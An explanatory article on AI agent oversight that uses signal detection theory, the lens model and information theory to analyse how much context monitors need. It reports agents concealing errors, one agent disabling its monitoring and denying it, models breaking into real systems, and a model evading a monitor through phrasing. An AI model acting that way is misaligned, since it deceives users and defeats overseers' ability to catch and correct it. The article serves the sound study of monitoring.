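# How much context an overseer needs to judge AI actions accurately

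## What does an overseer of AI agents judge, and what can it be shown?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, filling in web forms or moving money. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists research reports, online purchases and software development among the jobs that agents can do. An agent takes many steps between human instructions, and its mistakes affect real files and accounts, so developers and users assign overseers to judge its behaviour. An overseer may be a person, such as a programmer who approves an agent's commands one by one, or a monitor, which is an AI model that reads what an agent does and flags whatever looks harmful or dishonest.

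An overseer can judge only what it is shown, so someone has to decide what to show it. It might see a single command, or the whole record of a ten-hour job along with the agent's written reasoning. It might also be told which model it is watching and how that model behaved last week. Adding context takes time and money, and some of it misleads the overseer. Psychologists use the lens model to split a judge's accuracy into parts, but no published study appears to have applied it to overseers of agents while varying all these kinds of context. The evidence comes from separate experiments that measured different things.

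### The record an agent leaves

An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and their results. The programs that run coding agents write this record automatically, and *AgentSpy* (2026) describes it as a sequence of thoughts, actions and results. The "thoughts" are the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Many authors count this text as part of the trajectory, as does Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. When studying oversight, it is better to count the reasoning separately, because a designer can show an overseer the actions and withhold the reasoning.

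Even a complete trajectory can leave out some of what an agent did. *AgentSpy* points out that when an agent runs a helper script, the log records one command but none of the files the script opened or the outside computers it contacted. The log also doesn't always show what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight, where what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

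A context condition is a fixed rule about what the overseer sees, and these rules differ widely between working systems. The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally read only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor wasn't shown the agent's own prose because it might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, or the results that tools return because they might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic has since given the monitor some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The AI supervisor in *ReplayRCA* (2026), an experiment on catching agents' failures, reads far more: the task, the agent's standing instructions, the list of tools, the steps so far and the action about to happen.

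### One transfer under five context conditions

In an invented case, a user asks an agent to repay three friends for a weekend trip, using the amounts in a shared spreadsheet. The agent sends Ben $140. At the end, it tells the user it has repaid all three friends, $410 in total.

An overseer may be shown only **a single action or the final output**. If it sees only the transfer, it finds $140 going to Ben, who is on the list and is owed $140. If it sees only the closing message, it finds a total that matches the spreadsheet. It has nothing to flag in either case. Both checks also rely on the user's request, which is itself context. When Anthropic tried a monitor that read commands without the user's messages, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

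**The full trajectory** shows that six steps earlier the agent had already sent Ben $140, and the bank had returned the status "pending". The agent then sent the money again. Just before its closing message, it fetched the list of completed payments, which includes both transfers. The overseer can see that Ben has $280, that the user has spent $550, and that the reported total is false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in real use, where steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that follows whole trajectories. The trajectory still doesn't show why the agent paid Ben twice. If the agent had made its payments through a script, the log might contain only one line, with no sign of the duplicate.

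**The trajectory with reasoning.** If the chain of thought before the second transfer reads, "The first payment to Ben failed, so it needs sending again," that suggests an honest mistake. If the text before the closing message instead reads, "Ben has been paid twice, but reporting it will only cause trouble," the overseer has grounds to think that the agent hid an error it had noticed, even though the transfers and the message are the same. Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute, summarising a 2026 report that drew on interviews with 25 experts, calls chain of thought the most informative signal that monitors currently have. Taylor says that monitoring actions alone gives a baseline for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. A repayment to a friend isn't obviously incriminating. But the reasoning may not mention the duplicate, and then it doesn't help the overseer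 tell whether the agent noticed it.

**The identity of the model.** Models differ in how they behave. In a simulated replication of a real security incident, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the agent that paid Ben ran on a model with a record of concealing its errors, an overseer would have reason to check the closing message against the bank's list. An overseer could not learn from the model's name that Ben was paid twice, and the name's usefulness depends partly on how rare misbehaviour is.

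**The history of past actions.** Earlier tasks can reveal patterns that no single trajectory could show. They might include four other duplicate payments, each made after a "pending" reply and followed by an apology to the user. The missing apology in this case would then stand out. Or every duplicate might have gone to Ben's account. A misread reply would then be a poor explanation, and the overseer would want to know whether someone had planted instructions where the agent would read them.

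The example adds the kinds of context one at a time, but a designer can combine them freely, for instance by giving a monitor the model's name but showing it only one action.

### Harm, error, deception and intent

An overseer of the transfer might have to judge whether it did harm, whether it was an error, whether the agent deceived the user, or whether the agent did so intentionally. These judgements require different evidence.

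Harm depends on what happened and on what the user had authorised. When Anthropic re-graded real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it rated the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on separate scales. The same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the store is private or public. If an agent makes a bank transfer, an overseer can judge it from the bank's ledger and the user's request, and the agent's reasoning adds nothing.

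An error is a departure from what the user wanted, whether or not it causes harm. If the bank had rejected the duplicate, the agent would have made the same mistake harmlessly. To judge error, an overseer needs to know the goal and the path the agent took towards it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describe how failures arise in the gap between goal, plan and execution, so that people must assess an agent's assumptions and intermediate steps as well as its output. The goal itself may be vague. If the spreadsheet has a separate column for petrol, two careful people could disagree about what Ben was owed. Under Anthropic's guide, such disagreement is a fault in the test, and a task needs rewriting if two experts would not independently reach the same verdict.

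To judge deception, an overseer has to compare what the agent told someone with what it did, so it needs both the message and the trajectory. Harmful and deceptive conduct overlap only in part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores each case in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Of 44 incidents, 25 involved both. This proportion can't be generalised to all agents, because the catalogue draws mostly on what companies chose to publish and an AI model did part of the grading.

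Intent is the hardest to establish. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager to help, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it with planted instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. An investigator has to tell these apart because the remedies differ, whereas a monitor that only has to block the action does not, since blocking is the right response to all four. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring component from a program and then told the user it had not. Both acts were established, yet ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" and thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence.

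### When the truth label is in dispute

An experimenter needs to know the right answers to score an overseer, and these are often missing for questions of intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

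One obstacle is that a learned reflex can look like a deliberate plan. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. To find out whether it means to deceive its owner, one would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that learned in training to summarise loan applications from disfavoured nationalities in more critical language. This got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model may have been concealing something, or it may only have acquired a habit of phrasing.

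Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Experimenters often induce lies by putting a model in a story. When Smith and colleagues cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard hiding a security breach from the president, it answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they struggled to get it to drop the claim, so "I am Qwen" may not have been a lie.

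Some researchers use a model's chain of thought to label its actions as deceptive or honest, which works when the model writes down its plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues object that this method labels all unwritten deception as honest. The problem is worse for research on context, because an overseer that reads the same reasoning used to assign the labels will look more accurate than it is.

Labels can also change when a case is re-examined. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. It called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it reclassified the behaviour as misaligned, after its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully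 change what the model did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Nobody disputed that the break-ins happened, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them. Accuracy figures for harm are therefore more reliable than figures for intent.

### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to flag

Suppose the labels are correct and an experimenter shows two overseers the same 100 bad cases and 100 good ones. An overseer's hit rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags.

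| | Hits (of 100 bad) | Misses | False alarms (of 100 good) | Correct passes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 62 | 38 | 2 | 98 | 80% |
| Overseer B | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% |

Both are right in 160 of 200 cases. B has more hits partly because it flags more cases of every kind, so anyone who looked only at hits would prefer it.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates the two abilities that overall accuracy mixes together. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give a short introduction. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the bad and good cases lie, on average, on the overseer's scale of evidence. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the overseer requires before it flags. The usual formulas are

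d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. For overseer A, d′ is 0.31 + 2.05 = 2.36 and c is 0.87. For overseer B, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c is 0. Overseer A tells the cases apart better and is also stricter. If it relaxed its criterion until it too caught 80 bad cases, it would wrongly flag about 6 good ones, where B flags 20.

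In Claude Code's monitor, adding a second stage changes both the criterion (c) and discrimination (d′). Anthropic first runs a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. In tests, the filter missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 routine ones. The second stage then reasons carefully about whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Most of this change comes from a stricter criterion for blocking, with c rising from about −0.07 to 0.85. But d′ also rises, from about 2.9 to 3.6, which suggests that the second stage improves discrimination too. The sample of 52 overeager actions is too small to be sure of the size of that gain.

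A hit rate alone is not enough to establish whether an overseer can tell dangerous commands from safe ones or just blocks readily. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the monitor caught 89%, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from this study for either. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 0.4% in the earlier test, so it probably didn't catch more just by blocking more readily, though that test used other commands and an earlier version of the monitor. The testers' hit rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have become less able to tell the commands apart, or just more willing to approve. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain how to distinguish these using false alarms, which increase when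 sensitivity falls and decrease when the criterion for raising an alarm becomes stricter.

Many monitors give each case a suspicion score and leave someone else to choose the cut-off. Researchers usually report the AUROC for these monitors, which is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one. If two bad cases score 9 and 6 and two good cases score 7 and 2, the bad case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. On the bell-curve assumption behind d′, overseer A would have an AUROC of about 0.95 and overseer B about 0.88, wherever each set its criterion. Because the AUROC averages over every cut-off, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the very low false-alarm rates needed in routine work.

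## How does the lens model split accuracy into parts?

An overseer with an AUROC of 0.6 does only a little better than guessing. The material may have held few signs of misbehaviour, or the overseer may have attended to the wrong signs or weighed them differently from case to case. The lens model is a way of telling these explanations apart, which the AUROC alone can't do. Medicine has the same problem. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgements had a correlation of −0.001 with how long the patients lived. The pathologists needed more information if the slides held too little, but more information might have made no difference if they were misreading the slides.

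### A hidden fact, its cues and a judge

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study visual perception. People can't perceive an object's size or distance directly, so they infer it from cues such as the image on the retina. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the comparison with a lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. A hidden fact produces many cues, as an object scatters light, and the judge combines the cues into one judgement, as a lens focuses the rays.

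*Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) uses the example of a tourist in Manhattan guessing the height of skyscrapers. The tourist can count floors, compare a tower with its neighbours, or recall the height of a familiar building at home. Each cue is an imperfect guide to the height. The cues also overlap, so when another building hides the lower floors, the tourist can compare the tower with its neighbours instead.

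Three correlations describe this situation. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relation. **Cue validity** is the correlation between a cue and the truth, **cue use** is the correlation between a cue and the judgement, and **achievement** is the correlation between the judgement and the truth. For an overseer of AI agents, the truth might be how serious an agent's misbehaviour was on a ten-point scale, and the judgement a suspicion score on the same scale. The cues might include an earlier payment to the same person or an error message that the agent ignored. (Lens researchers call the hidden fact "the criterion", which has nothing to do with the criterion in signal detection theory.)

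In 1955 Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgement. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. Researchers have since applied the model to weather forecasting, teaching, medicine and lie detection.

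### The equation

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch worked out in 1964 how to divide achievement into parts, and Ledyard Tucker gave the equation its usual form in the same year. The method starts with two regressions on the same cues and the same cases. A regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to some quantity. The first regression predicts the truth and the second predicts the judge's own judgements:

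truth = weighted sum of the cues + remainder

judgement = another weighted sum of the same cues + remainder

Tucker's equation then reads

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **Re, predictability,** is the correlation between the truth and the first weighted sum. It measures how much the cues reveal when someone weights them as well as possible. It belongs to the task and the material, and the judge has no influence on it.
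- **Rs, consistency,** is the correlation between the judgements and the second weighted sum. It measures how well one fixed set of weights reproduces what the judge did.
- **G, matching,** is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 when the judge's weights lead to the same ranking and spacing of cases as the best weights.
- **C** is the correlation between the two remainders. It is above zero when the judge gets something right that neither weighted sum captures, for instance by using a cue that the researcher left off the list.

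Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a mathematical identity, meaning that it holds for any set of judgements whether or not people think in weighted sums. This can be shown by scaling the truth and the judgements to a variance of 1, so that their correlation equals their covariance. Each consists of a weighted sum of the cues plus a remainder. A regression always leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the cues, so the remainder on one side is uncorrelated with the weighted sum on the other. That leaves only the covariance between the two weighted sums, which is G·Re·Rs, and the covariance between the two remainders, which is the term with C.

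A case with two cues shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an overseer scores bank payments, that the cues are an earlier payment to the same person and the size of the amount, and that the two cues are unrelated to each other. The earlier payment has a validity of 0.8 and the amount has a validity of 0.2. The overseer cares mostly about large amounts, so its cue use is 0.3 for the earlier payment and 0.6 for the amount. Then

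Re = √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.82

Rs = √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67

G = (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.82 × 0.67) = 0.65

If C is 0, achievement is the product of the other three terms, 0.36. The cues would have allowed an achievement of 0.82. The overseer falls short partly because it weights the cues wrongly and partly because it applies its own weights inconsistently.

### One action against a whole trajectory

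Suppose an overseer scores the same cases twice, first seeing a single action from each case and then seeing the full trajectory. The figures are invented, and C is 0 throughout.

| | Re | Rs | G | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.336 |
| Full trajectory | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.357 |
| Full trajectory, if Rs and G had held | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.476 |

Achievement rises by 0.021, while Re rises from 0.60 to 0.85 because trajectories provide much more information than single actions. The overseer weights the larger set of cues less well and less consistently, so it gets only 15% of the improvement it would have had with its earlier matching and consistency. An experimenter who measured only achievement might wrongly conclude that trajectories add little information.

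The parts can also help identify what to fix. Restoring G to 0.70 would raise achievement to 0.42, and restoring Rs to 0.80 would raise it to 0.41. A third option, which psychologists call bootstrapping, is to replace the overseer with an equation that applies the overseer's average weights to every case. This removes the inconsistency but keeps the imperfect weights, so its accuracy is G·Re, here 0.51.

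A similar pattern appears with real judges in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, which compares nurses' assessments of patients' risk in written cases and in physical simulations, which are closer to life. The nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients. Their consistency did not change, so the richer setting had not made them more erratic. Their G was lower, which means that they used the vital signs less in line with what those signs predict.

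### Why a monitor that always repeats itself can have a low Rs

Calling Rs "consistency" can be misleading. In the equation, Rs is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann describe it this way, but also as how reliably a judge reaches the same decision from the same information, which is a different quantity. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, also speak of consistency, but their diagram of the model uses the more accurate label "response linearity".

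The difference matters for AI monitors, because a developer can set one up to give the same answer whenever it reads the same text. Suppose a monitor flags an agent whenever the agent's report to the user doesn't match the bank's record on whether there was a second payment. The researcher has listed two cues: whether the record shows a second payment, and whether the report mentions one. In 100 cases, all four combinations are equally common. The monitor flags 25 of the 50 cases where the record shows a second payment, and 25 of the 50 where it doesn't. The same is true of the other cue. Neither cue is correlated with the flags, so no weighted sum of the two can predict them, and Rs is 0 even though the monitor is perfectly consistent.

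If disagreement between record and report is also what makes a case deceptive, the monitor is always right. Re is 0 as well, for the same reason, and all of the monitor's achievement comes from the second term of the equation, where C is 1. If the researcher adds a third cue, "record and report disagree", then Re, Rs and G all become 1 and the second term becomes 0. The size of each part therefore depends on which cues the researcher includes. This is a particular problem in studies of deception, because if a researcher codes an agent's actions and its message only as separate cues, the overseer's skill will appear in C, where it is easy to dismiss as noise.

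Rs can also be low because a judge keeps switching between cues. Brunswik considered this sensible, because any given cue may be missing. Scholten and colleagues object that a regression assigns each judge one set of weights for the whole experiment, so it can't show when the judge switched. A judge who learns during a session which cues to look for would appear inconsistent.

Rs can also be low because the overseer is erratic. Showing it some cases twice tests for this. If it gives different answers to identical material, erratic judgment is part of the reason Rs is low. If it repeats its answers and Rs is still low, it is following a rule that the weighted sum doesn't describe.

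### How large the parts usually are

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens studies from five decades. Their 2007 working paper covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements on matters from intelligence to the weather. The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers, but its main conclusions are the same. The averages below are from the working paper.

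| Tasks | Achievement | G | Re | Rs | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Chance to learn during the study | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| No chance to learn | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

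On average, the three main parts are about the same size, and each lowers a perfect score by roughly a fifth. C is small, but Karelaia and Hogarth set it to 0 for the many experiments in which the researchers gave no value for it. Where judges had to find the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13.

Judges with more than three cues had a much lower G than judges with two or three, while their Rs was no lower. This resembles the trajectory example, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups had different tasks. If people had been adding cues to the same task, we would expect Re to differ between the groups, but it was the same for all three. About four in five were laboratory studies, often with cues that the experimenters had constructed. The comparison shows that people weight many cues worse than few, but not what happens when an overseer gets more context about the same case.

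In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to identify the cues themselves had a higher G (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower Rs (0.75 against 0.83) than judges who were given the cues. An overseer reading a raw trajectory is like the first group, and one using a dashboard of warning signs is like the second. Judges had the lowest achievement (0.51) when one cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined, and the highest (0.66) when all cues deserved equal weight. This is discouraging for oversight, where the correct judgment may depend on a single line in a long log.

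Across tasks, achievement correlated most strongly with G (0.77), followed by Rs (0.52) and Re (0.40). Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that predictability limits what judges can achieve but explains little of the difference between them. The choice of tasks may partly explain this, since experimenters studying judgement have little reason to pick tasks where the cues are useless for predicting the outcome.

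Practice seems to have helped (see the last two rows of the table), and the most useful feedback was information about how the cues relate to the truth. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the outcome of each case improved judgement. Overseers of agents seldom learn whether the cases they passed were harmless, so the row without learning is probably closest to their situation. Bootstrapping, which applies the judges' own weights with perfect consistency, would have raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64.

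All these judges were people, and their achievement varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann analysed 49 tasks without feedback and found that achievement ranged from about zero for psychologists and case managers predicting violence in prison to 0.98 for students forecasting sales.

### Where the method misleads

The equation uses correlations, but most questions about an agent have a yes-or-no answer. A correlation between two yes-or-no quantities depends on how common each answer is, so it changes with the share of bad cases even if the overseer still flags the same percentage of bad cases and of good ones. Overseer A from the earlier comparison flags 62% of bad cases and 2% of good ones, and overseer B flags 80% and 20%. When half of the cases are bad, the correlation between flags and the truth is 0.64 for A and 0.60 for B. When 1 case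 in 100 is bad, it drops to 0.38 for A and 0.15 for B.

Serious misbehaviour is rare in real use and common in test sets, so a researcher can't compare lens figures from the two. The nurses' study used a version of the equation built on logistic regression, which predicts probabilities and suits yes-or-no judgements better. Splitting a graded outcome into two classes also lowers the lens figures, as do errors in the truth labels. When Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected for such flaws in the human studies, their estimates of the lens components rose.

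Correlations also don't reflect where the overseer sets its criterion. If a monitor adds two points to every suspicion score, its achievement stays the same, as do G, Re, Rs and C, but it will flag many more cases at a fixed cut-off. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared the weights that language models give to facts about loan applicants with the weights implied by a lender's past decisions. On the same 600 applications, half of them good risks, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Yet their accuracy was close to chance, at 52.5% and 48.3%, and both models' weights had almost nothing in common with the lender's. Those scores don't show that one model turned down nearly everyone, so an experimenter who uses the lens model on overseers also has to report the hit and false-alarm rates.

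A correlation also treats errors in both directions alike, although a missed theft and a needless alarm rarely do equal harm. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the equation in effect penalises the square of each error, which may not suit real decisions.

**Correlated cues** make it hard to tell what a judge relies on. Suppose an agent's failed commands show up both in the returned results and in its reasoning, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.9. The truth depends only on the results, but the overseer looks only at the reasoning. G is then 0.9, although the overseer gives no weight to the cue that matters. The overseer would judge well until it met an agent that didn't write about its failures. To learn which cue an overseer uses, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant.

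The most serious problem for research on context is **overfitting**. Adding cues to a regression always makes it fit the cases at hand at least as well, even if the new cues are worthless. With n cases and k cues of pure noise, Re² averages k/(n − 1). In 100 cases, four meaningless cues give an Re of about 0.20, and thirty give about 0.55. A researcher who codes four features of a single action and thirty features of a trajectory could therefore find a large but false rise in predictability. Rs rises in the same way. Human studies have run this risk too. In the study of prison violence, judges had 17 cues on each of 33 inmates, and 17 random numbers per inmate would be expected to produce an Re of about 0.7.

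The remedy is to fit the weights on some cases and test them on others. Weller and Barkett did this when they estimated how well a weighted sum could predict the loan decisions, using a form of regression that limits extreme weights. On new cases, extra cues can lower the measured Re as well as raise it. The equation also no longer holds exactly, because the remainders in new cases may correlate with the cues.

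### The most that extra context can add

Re measures only what a weighted sum of the listed cues can predict. Information theory gives an upper limit on accuracy without that restriction. It assumes an ideal judge who knows exactly how often each possible piece of evidence accompanies misbehaviour and always picks the more probable answer. Seeing more never lowers this judge's average accuracy, because the judge can disregard whatever doesn't help. This holds even if the extra material is full of false statements, since the judge also knows how often agents write them.

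Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much such a judge can gain from reading an agent's reasoning. They use four letters. X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output that follows, and Y is what the monitor has to determine, for instance whether the agent's code cheats its tests. They compare a monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads the prompt alone. The difference in accuracy between the ideal versions of the two is δ, and

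0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X))

I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between Y and Z given X. It measures how much, on average, reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the prompt. The unit here is the nat, and settling a fifty-fifty question takes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the reasoning adds no information about Y beyond what the prompt gave, both the mutual information and the gain are 0.

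If I = 0.02 nats, the bound is √0.04 = 0.20, so the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The real gain may be much smaller. For example, if two answers are equally likely given the prompt, and the reasoning contains a hint that is right 60% of the time, the hint provides almost exactly 0.02 nats and raises accuracy by 10 points.

When misbehaviour is rare, extra information may not improve accuracy at all. If 1 case in 100 is bad, a judge who always answers "fine" is right 99% of the time. If a suspicious phrase appears in 2% of cases, and a fifth of those are bad, the phrase carries about 0.009 nats, and the bound allows a gain of 14 points. But a case with the phrase is still probably fine, so the ideal judge never changes its answer and δ is 0. The phrase would still help a monitor that scores cases for suspicion and passes the top few to a person, and it would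 improve the monitor's AUROC. The bound also stops being useful for large amounts of information. An ideal judge is right at least half the time on a yes-or-no question without any help, so δ can't exceed 0.5, and the formula reaches that value at 0.125 nats.

Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that already sees the output gains nothing from the reasoning. This assumption is reasonable for a question like whether code cheats its tests, but not for intent, because two agents can produce the same output with different intentions. But the argument for the bound, which uses Pinsker's inequality (a standard result on how far two sets of probabilities can differ), works for any kind of context. X can stand for whatever the overseer already sees, such as a single action, and Z for whatever a designer might add, such as the rest of the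 trajectory or the name of the model.

One might expect reasoning to be informative whenever the agent needs it to do its task. Anwar and colleagues show that this isn't enough. The information that the reasoning carries about the output splits exactly into two amounts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first amount is information about the answer the monitor needs, and the second is information about everything else in the output. An agent's reasoning might determine the order in which the agent pays three friends but contain no hint of whether it will report a duplicate payment. All of the reasoning's information would then be in the second amount, and it would not help a monitor detect concealment.

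### How a real monitor falls short

A real monitor doesn't know the true probabilities. Anwar and colleagues treat it as making two guesses. It first uses the prompt and the reasoning to guess what the agent will output, then guesses whether an output like that has the property in question. They show that the difference in accuracy between the ideal monitor and the real one is at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of two errors.

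The **information gap** is the error in the first guess, measured as the average distance between the agent's actual probabilities for its next output and the probabilities the monitor assigns, given the same reasoning. The **elicitation error** is the error in the second guess, measured as the average distance between the correct verdict on an output and the monitor's verdict. Both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grow as they diverge. If each error is 0.01 nats, ε is at most 0.02 and the monitor can fall short of the ideal by up to 0.20, twice the gain from the 60% hint. So a real monitor that reads the reasoning can be less accurate than an ideal one that never saw it, even though reading it can't make an ideal judge less accurate.

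The two errors have different remedies. A developer can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the agent better, or by training the monitor on samples of the agent's prompts, reasoning and outputs. In theory, the gap disappears if the agent's own model does the monitoring. To reduce the elicitation error, a developer needs a more capable monitor, more computation for each case, or instructions that draw out the right judgement more reliably. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger one for current models, which have little ability to hide meaning in their reasoning. They cite other researchers' results, in which monitors failed because a misleading justification distracted them, but they did not measure the two errors in those monitors.

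The analysis by Anwar and colleagues and the lens model both separate what the material could reveal to the best possible judge from how far the actual judge falls short. The lens model measures the first part with Re, and the analysis measures it with mutual information. They divide the shortfall differently. A monitor that understands what an agent did but treats every honest mistake as deception has a large elicitation error, while one that misunderstands the agent's reasoning has a large information gap. In a lens study, the first would have a low G, and the second probably would too. Erratic judgement, which lowers Rs, has no term of its own in the analysis by Anwar and colleagues, because their monitor always chooses the answer it considers most probable.

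The lens model is easier to apply than the two errors. A researcher can calculate its parts from a few hundred judgements, a list of cues and a set of correct labels, whereas the two errors depend on an agent's probabilities for every output it might have produced. But the lens model's results depend on how the researcher lists the cues. For the monitor that compares the bank's record with the agent's report, Re is 0 if the researcher lists the two as separate cues, even though an ideal judge who saw both would always be right.

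## What do studies of human lie detection say about context?

Since at least 1941, psychologists have tested how well people spot lies. In a typical experiment, a judge watches a stranger talk for about a minute and then decides whether the stranger was lying. An overseer who sees only an agent's closing message is in a similar position. Some later experiments also gave the judges background facts, and a few researchers used the lens model to find out where accuracy is lost.

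### Judging a stranger's word

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. They left out experiments in which the judges knew the speaker, had training or used an aid such as a polygraph. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

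If a lie counts as the bad case, these judges had a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. Their d′ averaged 0.24, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. Their criterion was about 0.17, so they leaned slightly towards believing people. Accuracy varied little from study to study, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points after Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance differences between small groups of judges. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53). The groups therefore differed much more in how suspicious they were than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

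The judges' accuracy depended somewhat on what they could see and hear. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that compared media directly, judges did better with a written transcript than with silent video, and no worse, within the margin of error, than with a full recording. Some judges had also seen the speaker before, which gave them a little history to go on. In 21 direct comparisons, these judges averaged 55.9%, and judges who had not seen the speaker before averaged 52.3%.

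### Wrong cues or weak cues?

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested two competing explanations for why judges do badly at detecting lies. Judges might look for the wrong signs, in which case their matching (G in the lens model) would be low and training could help. Liars might also show little sign of lying, in which case predictability (Re) would be low and training could do little.

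They collected figures on cue use, covering 66 cues and 153 groups of speakers, then compared them with an earlier collection of figures on cue validity. Five of the cues show the pattern. A minus sign means that speakers who showed more of the cue seemed less deceptive (middle column) or were less likely to be lying (right-hand column).

| Cue | Cue use | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
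| Account seems inconsistent or ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Account is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Account is detailed | −0.37 | −0.20 |
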